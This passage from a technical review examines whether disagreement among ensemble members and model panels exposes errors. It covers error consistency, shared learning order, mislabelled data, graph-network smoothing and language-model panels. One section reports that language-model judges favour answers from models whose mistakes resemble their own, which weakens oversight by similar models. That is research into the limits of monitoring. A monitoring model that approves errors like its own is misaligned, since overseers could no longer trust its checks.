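The next experiment supports treating disagreement between networks as a way to detect errors. Meding and colleagues removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong, then calculated error consistency on the rest. It fell sharply and was close to zero for many pairs, so many of the networks failed almost independently on these images, although they were similarly accurate. The high consistency on the full set came mainly from the removed images.

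Part of the fall in κ comes from how the images were selected. With only two networks, removing the images that both got right or both got wrong would leave only images that exactly one got right, so the networks would appear perfectly opposed whatever they had learned. With 13 networks the effect is much weaker, but it still lowers κ. Meding and colleagues correctly point out that any two networks could still have agreed on the remaining images, but this doesn't rule out the bias.

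If the result is broadly right, a comparator works well on images that only some networks get wrong and badly on images that every network gets wrong. An average member was wrong on about 44% of the first group. If the members' errors on those images were fully independent, a comparator with five members would catch about 96% of a member's errors on them, because the other four would rarely all be wrong too. It would then catch about 52% of one member's errors overall, compared with 54% for all 13 networks, because the images that every network gets wrong limit how many errors a comparator can catch.

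People can often recognise the images that every network misclassifies just by looking at them. Meding and colleagues showed nine volunteers pairs of images, one that every network classified correctly and one that none did. The volunteers picked out the harder image 81% of the time. In a second test, eight volunteers described what the images contained. The networks' average accuracy was 61% on images where the objects looked normal and 34% on images where they were presented very oddly, for example from an unusual viewpoint. Accuracy was also lower on images that showed several kinds of object or had no clear main subject.

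### Wrong labels among the shared failures

Some apparent shared failures are errors in the dataset's labels. If annotators labelled a wolf as a dog, every network that correctly labels it a wolf is counted as wrong. Meding and colleagues used a list of automatically flagged label errors and concluded that such errors contributed only a little to the shared failures.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used newer labels and found that wrong labels contributed more to shared failures. Annotators had relabeled the entire ImageNet validation set from scratch, marking every noticeable object, and judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Guo then ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. All 66 failed on 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. Of those on which the annotators had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong original label.

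Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a network could name one that was present and still be marked wrong. Only 204 images, about 0.4% of the validation set, had a correct label, showed a single labelled object, and were misclassified by all 66 classifiers.

The 61% does not apply directly to the 14.3% of images that all 13 of Meding and colleagues' networks misclassified. Guo shows that the share of wrong labels rises as the set of images that every model gets wrong shrinks, because almost any number of classifiers will all get a mislabelled image wrong. Of the 10.8% of images that all four models in one group got wrong, 41% had wrong labels. A single ResNet-50 got about a quarter of all images wrong, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Interpolating between these figures suggests that a little over a third of the 14.3% had wrong labels. That would leave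 genuine shared failures on about 9% of all images, still far more than independence predicts.

Wrong test labels make ensembles look worse at detecting errors than they are. When all members correctly identify a mislabelled wolf, the comparator rightly raises no alarm, but the benchmark records a silent failure. On CIFAR-10, where strong classifiers misclassify few images, a handful of wrong labels can account for most of these recorded failures. Guo fitted eight simple classifiers to the outputs of networks trained on ImageNet. The strictest combined tests left only 13 to 36 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

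### A shared order of learning

Networks also resemble one another during training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different starting weights and data orders. After each pass through the data, they recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly. This share estimates 1 − θ(x) at that stage of training.

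Before training, the copies guessed at random. Within a few passes through the training data, nearly all copies were right or nearly all were wrong on most images. As accuracy improved, the copies learned to classify the remaining images correctly in almost the same order. When they were wrong, they also tended to give the same label, and a comparator can't detect an error when the labels match. Hacohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in other image collections and in networks that sorted programming questions by topic.

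Each image's score for how early it was learned was the share of networks in a group that classified it correctly, averaged over all of training. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another convolutional design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. Training separate groups on separate random parts of the data barely changed the order in which images were learned.

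The comparison with AlexNet suggests why a weaker member often adds little. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify and then learned others. If the stronger network correctly classified every image that the weaker one did, the weaker one would be wrong on every image that the stronger one got wrong, and Machida's overlap α would be 1. The weaker network could then expose an error only by giving a different wrong label.

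The common learning order depends on both the data and the type of model. It largely disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured stripes, points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, or photographs with randomly shuffled labels. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. But the networks learned most of the images that AdaBoost did, so a different learning order doesn't guarantee different errors at the end of training.

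The 27 networks agreed less on images that looked less like their training data, and Hacohen and colleagues suggested that this could help detect unfamiliar inputs. But the networks still agreed more than they would have by labeling the images at random, even though the unfamiliar images belonged to none of their classes, so every label was wrong.

### Members that learn nearly the same function

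The evidence so far comes mostly from image classification. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), earlier research hadn't established when to expect separately trained networks to agree in their predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) gives a partial answer for graph neural networks, which agree much more strongly.

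Graph neural networks process data made of linked items, such as the junctions of a road network or the atoms of a molecule. Vieira and colleagues studied a common type in which each layer updates an item by combining its information with that of its neighbours. They trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets, changing only the random seed between networks.

Their first test was to predict traffic speeds at points on a road network from measurements at other points. They scored each method by negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes predictions that are confident and wrong. A baseline method ignored the road network and always predicted the average speed, with the spread of the training data as its uncertainty.

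| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the baseline, but its uncertainty estimates were so overconfident that it scored worse overall. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere, even far from the measured points. The uncertainty of the Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar speeds, grew with distance from the measured points.

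On the other datasets the ensembles usually beat the baseline, but they improved little on a single network. Vieira and colleagues measure the gain as the increase in the probability assigned to the correct answers. In earlier work, mainly on images, ensembles raised this probability by about 20%. With graph networks the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for numerical predictions, reaching at most about 14%. Most of the gain came from slightly better predictions, because averaging smoothed out the differences between training runs, and little came from better uncertainty estimates.

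The ensemble members barely disagreed. In classification, the mutual information between them rarely exceeded a tenth of its scale. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five. When Vieira and colleagues used two of the datasets to test the ensembles on parts of the graph unlike those used for training, accuracy fell substantially, but the ensembles' gains stayed below 3%. Disagreement did not become more useful as errors became more common, even though operators need it most then.

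The members computed nearly the same function with different weights, so comparing weights alone would have made them look diverse. Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into a single network. If the members had settled in one region of low loss, the averaged network should have done at least as well as any of them, but it generally did worse.

### Smoothing as a common cause

Vieira and colleagues link the agreement to the way graph networks combine information from neighbours, which tends to make neighbouring predictions similar. They measure this smoothness by an energy E, the sum of squared differences between the predictions z at linked points:

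E(z) = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², summed over all links

Suppose that every member fits the training labels exactly and that the average energy of the members' predictions is at most B. Let E_min be the lowest energy of any predictions that fit those labels. Vieira and colleagues prove that V, the variance between members summed over all points, obeys:

V ≤ (B − E_min) / λ

The number λ depends on the graph and is small when some points are poorly connected to the labelled ones. Members can therefore disagree widely only if their predictions are rougher than the labels require or if some points are nearly cut off from the training data.

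Three points in a row illustrate the bound. The outer two have labels 0 and 1, and z is a member's prediction for the middle one. The energy is z² + (1 − z)², which has a minimum of 0.5 at z = 0.5, and λ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 0.6, the variance of z between members is at most (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.22, however many seeds the developer tries.

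The bound uses labels only at the training points, so it limits disagreement between members even where their predictions are wrong. If the true value at the middle point were 5, perhaps because of a local fault, every member would still predict a value near 0.5. The architecture would then be the common cause of the failure.

The explanation is incomplete. The bound doesn't account for how training proceeds, and the Bayesian version of the same kind of network gave better uncertainty estimates on the road data. Vieira and colleagues also measured how well the predictions fitted the data, not how many individual errors disagreement would have exposed. But their results on the datasets with numerical predictions fit the theory well in one respect. The ensemble gained most on the dataset where neighbours tend to differ, and its members also disagreed most there relative to the noise they predicted.

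### Large pretrained vision models

Few developers can afford to train a large vision model several times with different seeds. Recent measurements mostly compare models from different developers or repeated answers from one model, so they give only indirect evidence of how training with a new seed would change a model.

Guo's experiment included 36 such models outside the set of 66 ImageNet classifiers. Twenty-two had learned from images paired with text, and 14 had trained on larger collections, some with billions of images, before their developers adapted them to ImageNet. Guo tested all 36 on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. They averaged 22% accuracy, although about half of their apparent errors involved wrong labels. They averaged 44% on the 444 images for which two separate sets of annotators confirmed the label and found no other object.

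Images that are hard for ordinary classifiers also tend to be hard for models with different training data and objectives. But these newer models were right on almost half of the confirmed images, so pairing one with an older classifier could expose some errors that the older classifiers share.

*ReefNet* (2025) compared two large models on 23,043 pictures of corals. BioCLIP2 is a model for recognising living things, and Qwen3-VL is a general model for images and text. Both were right on 20,348 pictures and both were wrong on 940, so exactly one was right on the other 1,755. Their labels differed on 2,222 pictures, which means they gave different wrong answers on 467 and the same wrong answer on 473.

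These counts imply an error consistency of about 0.48, well below the 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found for their ResNet-18 variants. If the models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 143 pictures. A comparator would have caught about 74% of an average model's errors, partly because the models gave different labels in half of their joint failures. It would have missed the other half, 473 pictures on which both models gave the same wrong label. BioCLIP2's confidence in that label was above 0.90 on 280 of them.

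The shared failures were concentrated in a few coral genera. Both models failed on 30.8% of *Gardineroseris* pictures, often misclassifying them as *Porites*, and on 28.0% of *Acanthastrea* pictures. For the four most common genera, the joint failure rate was between 0.5% and 1.7%. An operator who mainly needs to find the rare corals would not see this difference in an overall detection rate.

Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper than running two models, but it gives less variety. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on following tangled lines and listing eight colours in order, with three runs per model on 300 images. Error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs were both wrong, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, even though a very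 large number of wrong lists were possible. Random sampling therefore explains only a small part of these errors. The repeated runs used the same weights, so a separately trained copy might differ more.

Sharing a pretrained model could have a similar effect on members that developers then train separately. In a related case, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight different pretrained language models to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and found that errors were correlated across most pairs. In their image experiment, by contrast, the errors of small convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of classifier. Li and colleagues attribute the wider correlation among the language models to the models' shared transformer design. Overlap in the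 models' pretraining text could also explain it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

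## What disagreement adds to a single network's confidence

Networks trained from different seeds disagree mostly on images that only some of them get wrong. A single network may already report low confidence on many of those images. If so, an alarm on one network's confidence would catch the same errors as the comparator, and counting the two as separate safeguards would overstate the system's protection.

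Two confident members of an ensemble can contradict each other, so comparing their predictions can in principle reveal an error that neither member's confidence reveals. How useful this is depends on how often trained networks confidently disagree.

### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with a measure of uncertainty that is simpler than entropy:

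U(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)²

U is 0 when all the probability sits on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Like entropy, it splits into a disagreement term and an average over the members:

U(p̄) = V + (1/M) · [U(p₁) + … + U(p_M)]

V is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If two members both output (0.95, 0.05), each has U = 0.095 and V is 0. If one of them outputs (0.05, 0.95) instead, each still has U = 0.095, but V rises to 0.405.

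If members diverge because they lack relevant training data, V should be higher on unfamiliar images even when the members' average uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each ensemble had five networks with the same architecture but different seeds. The shifted test images came from CINIC-10, from new collections that other researchers had gathered following the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet procedures, and from synthetically corrupted versions of both datasets.

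Overall, members disagreed more on the shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared. It was about 1% in their main examples, and in most other cases it was small or not statistically significant. Mutual information gave the same result as V. Members disagreed more on the shifted images overall because they were individually unsure about more of them.

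A Gaussian process behaves differently. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points on one side of an interval and tested it on the other side. Its variance was much higher there, even after they controlled for the noise in the data.

The shifts in the image tests were moderate, since the images still belonged to the classes the networks had learned. A few corrupted sets, such as heavy Gaussian noise for one DenseNet ensemble, raised disagreement considerably at a given level of member uncertainty, but the effect was not consistent across networks.

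A bigger limitation for safety is that the experiment compared familiar images with shifted ones, while a comparator has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Even if the two groups have the same average disagreement, disagreement could be higher on errors within each group, and it could still help on particular inputs. The baseline also favors confidence, because it averages the uncertainty of five members, while an operator with one network has only one value.

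### Comparison with one larger network

The variance V also measures how much averaging improves the prediction when the loss is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). V then equals the gap D between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, whether the ensemble is right or wrong. When the members share a confident error, V is close to zero, so averaging barely improves the prediction.

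Abe and colleagues asked whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had about the same Brier score, and measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 on each image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 across the newly collected images. Some of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured from the same small network's score. However, the ensemble and the larger network resembled each other about as closely as two ensembles or two single networks of matching quality.

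The ensembles were also about as accurate on shifted images as one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images. Mixing architectures didn't change this.

A developer can therefore replace the ensemble's vote with a larger network, but would lose the warning that comes from disagreement among the members, because the larger network gives only one answer. These results count against the idea that disagreement measures a special kind of uncertainty, but they don't show that a comparator is useless.

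### Images from outside the training classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested more distant shifts in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of images outside those classes, including textures, medical images and random noise. The table shows how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image received a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The energy score is high when a network's raw outputs for all classes are low.

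| Score | Average over nine collections | Nature photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Mean member entropy | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Mutual information | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Energy of one network | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| Mean member energy | 90.2% | 92.4% |

Disagreement alone, measured by mutual information, did worse than the entropy of a single network. The entropy formula suggests why. With C classes, total entropy can't exceed ln C, so:

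I ≤ ln C − mean member entropy

When all members are very unsure, their predictions cannot differ much. Mutual information can therefore stay low even when every member correctly loses confidence on unfamiliar images.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the ensemble's advantage to averaging the five members' uncertainties. Each member's uncertainty is an imperfect detector of unfamiliar images, but the members make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out. On this account, measuring how much the members disagree adds little. Averaging could also explain the good calibration that Ovadia and colleagues found, since they scored the averaged prediction.

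The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained ResNet was confident about them. Mutual information was the best score there. An operator most needs a second channel in this case, although choosing images this way puts confidence scores at a disadvantage. The ranking also varies between datasets. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found mutual information the more informative score for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images.

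### Variance as the effect of a wider model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a mathematical explanation of the link between disagreement and network size. They study random-feature regression, which resembles a network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights θ. With D hidden features φ, the prediction is:

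h(x) = (1/√D) · [θ₁ · φ(ω₁, x) + … + θ_D · φ(ω_D, x)]

The random values ω play the part of the seed. The model is overparameterized when D is larger than the number of training examples N, which lets it fit every example exactly. Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many features, h∞, at every input x. Variance is the mean squared distance from the average, so:

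variance of h(x) across members = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

The variance is therefore the expected squared change in the prediction if the developer made the model infinitely wide. Low variance means that extra width would hardly change the prediction, whether or not it is correct. If the infinite-width prediction h∞(x) is wrong and the members' predictions are close to it, they share the error, and adding members only brings their average closer to h∞(x).

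In one special case, the variance does measure a lack of data. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, then:

variance of h(x) = r²(x) · S / (D − N − 1)

S is the same for every input, and r²(x) is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which is small near the training examples. The variance then ranks inputs correctly, but its size depends on the width of the model. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 201 to 1,101 divides the variance by ten without any new data. With more realistic features, the ranking can also be wrong. In a small numerical example with ReLU features, which are common in neural networks, the variance and the Gaussian process's uncertainty differed considerably across the inputs.

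The proof doesn't apply directly to deep networks, because their hidden features also change during training. Its result is exact only without regularization, though Dern and colleagues show that a small amount makes little difference. When they trained ordinary networks on 12,000 examples to predict California house prices, ensembles had nearly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. This supports the claim about accuracy, but it doesn't test whether disagreement identifies wrong predictions. For image classifiers, the best support is still the correlation of about 0.8 that Abe and colleagues measured.

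### Disagreement in larger networks

If disagreement reflects a network's limited width, it should shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports this pattern and proposes that a large network already acts as an ensemble because its layers average over many internal parts.

Kirsch started with explicit ensembles of ensembles, which average the members in groups of M and compare only the group averages. The variance between groups is then 1/M of the variance between single members, because averaging hides the disagreement within each group. In a small regression problem with four training points, disagreement between ten groups faded as the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the data. Kirsch then divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into equal groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on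 photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became slowly worse at separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Part of the drop may come from having fewer groups to compare.

Widening the individual networks in an ensemble had the same effect. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the hidden layers up to 64 times as wide. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. A threshold set for narrow networks would therefore flag fewer inputs when used with wide ones. A developer can lower the threshold, though, and the wider networks were slightly better at separating clothing from digits. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, however, found that detection became significantly worse with width in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

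To recover the lost disagreement, Kirsch trained ten masks for one of the widest networks, each keeping a different subset of its weights. The training rewarded masks for classifying the digits correctly and for differing from one another. The resulting subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, though some of that disagreement may have come from the reward for differing. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

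A second method needed no training. Many vision models compute features for separate regions of an image and average them before classifying it. Kirsch removed the averaging from pretrained ImageNet models, so that each region produced its own prediction, and rejected images based on how much the regions disagreed. For the ResNet models, this gave better accuracy on the remaining images than rejecting by the original model's entropy, but worse calibration. After temperature scaling, the accuracy advantage remained only among the least uncertain images, where confidence alone helps least. Kirsch calls the results mixed and says they don't prove that large networks act as ensembles. Vieira and colleagues also showed, for graph networks, that width is not the only reason members agree.

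### What varying the seed estimates

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account based on the frequentist question of how much a result would change if someone collected the data again. They approximate this with a bootstrap, training many networks, each on a different random weighting of the training examples, and calculating the mutual information between the networks. They prove that, with enough data, the result matches the Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty, provided that the model can represent the truth and has a single best setting of its parameters.

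Since each run can also use a new seed, the estimate has two parts:

bootstrap uncertainty = part due to the data + part due to the seed

A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it can estimate only the part due to the seed. Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks. The table gives slopes from lines fitted across the test inputs, with the seed part set to 1.

| Task | Data part | Ensemble disagreement | Rank correlation of ensemble disagreement with seed part |
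|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On these figures, an ensemble's disagreement is roughly 54% to 78% of the full bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture most of a well-founded measure.

The theorem supports this conclusion less than it appears to. If a network had a single best setting of its parameters and training always found it, changing the seed would make no difference. The large seed part therefore suggests that these networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, which Jain and Bates admit are doubtful for deep networks. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the truth, which rules out errors that persist in every member however much data the developer collects.

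Jain and Bates advise reducing uncertainty by training a larger ensemble, which may work better than collecting more data. This fits the capacity explanation well, because uncertainty that a developer can remove without new data does not come only from a lack of data. They compared measures of uncertainty with one another but did not count how many errors the measures would detect.

### Cases in which confidence failed

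In some recent experiments, disagreement rose while confidence gave little or no warning. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained 100 networks to forecast El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. They trained the networks on simulations of 1850 to 1949 and tested them on simulations that continued to 2098 under global warming.

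The forecasts became less accurate during the 21st century, and disagreement rose from about 2040. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' average entropy fell slightly, so they became more confident as their accuracy declined. An alarm based on their own uncertainty would have become less likely to go off. These forecasts are a clear exception to the pattern Abe and colleagues found, in which disagreement rose and fell with member uncertainty.

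The result averages over many forecasts, so it shows that disagreement can reveal a change in conditions, which is easier than identifying individual errors. McAfee and Barnes note that disagreement didn't predict the size of the errors. Accuracy fell most for forecasts that started during La Niña, the cold phase of the cycle, but disagreement rose about equally in all phases.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, found a similar contrast in brain scans. They trained three networks with different seeds to outline tumours, then degraded the scans of 271 patients. Under a severe brightness distortion, one network's calibration error rose by about 25% but its average uncertainty rose by only 5%, while disagreement between the three networks rose by 23%. Under severe blur, disagreement rose by 31%.

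The comparison exaggerates the advantage of disagreement, because Shet and colleagues measured it as a variance, which is a squared quantity. A 23% higher variance means a spread only about 11% wider. That is still more than 5%, but whether it is enough for a useful alarm depends on how much disagreement normally varies between patients. Shet and colleagues did not test an alarm threshold. They also found that as the distortions grew, disagreement became less reliable at showing which parts of the outline were wrong.

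A more direct test compares right and wrong answers at the same level of confidence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, ran this test on five language models from different developers. They measured each model's confidence by how similar its repeated answers to a question were. They then subtracted the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers, so a high score meant that a model's answers were more similar to each other than to those of the other models. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-consistency, wrong answers had significantly higher scores than right ones. The difference was weaker among less consistent answers, where a model's own variation already gives some warning.

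This is good evidence that comparison can expose confident errors, but the models in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiment differed in their training data and design as well as their seeds. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) also compared models from different developers, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Even such different models don't always expose each other's mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence. The sample contained only 12 shared errors, too few to show that the models matched more often than chance, and flawed questions may explain some of them.

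## Inputs on which every member is confidently wrong

People who treat disagreement between members as a way to detect errors assume that all members rarely make the same confident error. Those who reject the comparison with independent channels expect such errors to be common, because the members share so many possible causes of failure. Published counts can seem to support either view, partly because they measure different events.

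### Three kinds of joint error

Suppose every member misclassifies a photograph of a wolf. If one calls it a dog and another a fox, their labels differ and a comparator raises an alarm. If they all call it a dog but none is sure, the comparator stays silent, but an alarm on low confidence can still go off. If they all call it a dog with high confidence, neither alarm goes off. The probabilities of these events are ordered:

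P(all wrong, same answer, all confident) ≤ P(all wrong, same answer) ≤ P(all wrong)

Most studies report only how often all members are wrong, which can greatly overstate how many errors escape both alarms, disagreement and low confidence. In the *ReefNet* coral test, for example, the two models gave the same wrong label in about half of the cases where both were wrong. BioCLIP2 was more than 90% confident in about three-fifths of those, so at most about 30% of the shared errors would have escaped both alarms at that threshold.

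Other studies report only the ensemble's averaged prediction, but a high enough average implies that every member chose the same class. If five members give a class an average probability above 0.9, their probabilities sum to more than 4.5. Any four of them sum to at most 4, so each member must give the class more than 0.5 and therefore choose it. With M members, an average above 1 − 1/(2M) guarantees this.

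Error consistency, the measure of overlap that Geirhos and colleagues introduced, also mixes these events. Two models that are always wrong get the highest possible score even if they never give the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that separates different wrong answers and takes confidence into account. For multiple-choice questions with K options, the observed agreement c is the average over questions of:

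p₁(option 1) · p₂(option 1) + … + p₁(option K) · p₂(option K)

This is the probability that the two models agree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Independent models that spread the rest evenly over the wrong options would agree at the rate:

e = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

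CAPA is then (c − e)/(1 − e), the same form as error consistency. Suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete certainty and are wrong on the same 10%. Error consistency is 1 whichever wrong answers they give. CAPA is 1 if their wrong answers match and about 0.46 if they always differ. But CAPA also includes agreement on correct answers, so it doesn't count shared confident errors directly.

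### Counts from panels of language models

Most of the evidence on ensembles whose members differ only in their seeds concerns how often all members are wrong. Meding and colleagues found that all members were wrong on 14.3% of ImageNet images, but many of those images are mislabeled. Gottschalk and colleagues found error correlations near 1.0 among the members' most confident predictions, but they probably calculated these correlations from very few errors.

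Recent studies of language models provide more evidence on whether the wrong answers match. These studies use panels of models that differ in training data, design or size. Members that differ only in their random seeds would probably share more errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

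The 87% is less striking than it looks. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models picking at random among three wrong options would average 67%, and a single failing model would always score 100%. Shared wrong answers also matter more for voting than for detection, because a comparator can detect an error if even one member gives a different answer. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on only 5. On the other 205, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong, so their answers differed.

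Suppose a system used Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, with a comparator that raised an alarm whenever any of the 15 models disagreed. Gemini was wrong on 29 questions, and the comparator would have flagged at least 24 of those errors (83%). But it would have raised false alarms on 181 questions that Gemini answered correctly, 59% of the total. Weaker models make unanimous errors rare partly by disagreeing with correct answers, so a low rate of unanimous errors doesn't by itself show that a comparator is useful.

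Smaller panels have more unanimous errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 text-only radiology questions and formed four panels of three. Given only the questions, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong option 5.9% of the time on average. Three models that each erred independently on a fifth of the questions would all be wrong on only 0.8% of them, and would choose the same wrong option even less often.

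These errors match, but the 5.9% includes answers given with any level of confidence. Wind and colleagues measured each model's confidence separately, by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how stable the answer was. Average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 86.8% on wrong ones. About two-thirds of the errors that a radiologist had marked as likely to cause serious harm, delay or mismanagement had a confidence of at least 80%. An alarm that flagged answers below 80% confidence would therefore have missed most of the dangerous errors by individual models, and it would probably miss many of the unanimous ones too.

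### Similar errors in stronger models

Goel and colleagues found that language models' errors became more similar as accuracy rose, so the problem may not shrink on its own as models improve. They took the answers of 130 models to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group. They left out comparisons between models from the same developer, which might have copied from one another or shared training. CAPA, which measures how similar models' errors are, rose with accuracy on both sets of questions.

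More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often, but CAPA corrects for this. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the difficulty of the remaining errors doesn't seem to explain the trend either. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training makes models more alike. Goel and colleagues compared models of different ability rather than following any model over time, and they don't claim to have found the cause.

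Manrique and colleagues likewise found that the strongest models in their panel, from four different developers, gave the most similar answers. This is weaker evidence because they measured raw agreement, and models that are each right on more than 85% of questions have to agree on most of them.

Asking a second model to check the first one's answer, instead of comparing two separate answers, may not avoid the problem, because the checker may approve errors it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' free-text answers, with no correct answer to consult. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although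 the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Consistent labelling mistakes are perhaps the simplest cause of shared confident errors. The usual training loss rewards a network for giving each label a probability that matches how often it occurs. If annotators record one type of road sign as another 90% of the time, every member that fits the data well will give the wrong type a probability of about 0.9. If they make this mistake only 10% of the time, the wrong type gets about 0.1 and the members still answer correctly.

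*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that networks learn annotators' habits. A few ImageNet classes overlap, such as "tusker", which means any animal with tusks and so includes African elephants. A network can't always tell from the picture which of two valid labels an annotator chose, but more accurate networks match the annotator's choice more often. This habit is harmless because both labels are correct, but networks could learn a harmful one in the same way.

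Peychev and colleagues also add to the evidence that test labels make ensembles look worse than they are. They automatically classified the errors of 962 ImageNet models and found that, for some models, up to 60% of the errors were correct names for something else in the picture, such as a barn in a photograph labelled "ox". They also cite Vasudevan et al., whose expert panel reviewed 676 mistakes by two leading models and found that in 298 cases the model was right, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

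The share of serious errors that Peychev and colleagues couldn't explain fell as models became more accurate. They counted each model's errors separately, but the finding fits Guo's result that wrong labels make up a larger share of joint errors as those errors become rarer.

Some questions have no settled answer, so an alarm can't protect against wrong ones. All 15 models "failed" a Colombian question about when the criminal law begins to protect life, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to contested legal doctrine. Another of the hardest questions had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". Experts had reviewed every question, and 93% of those they kept had needed at least one edit, so even careful checking doesn't remove all such flaws.

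### Misleading features

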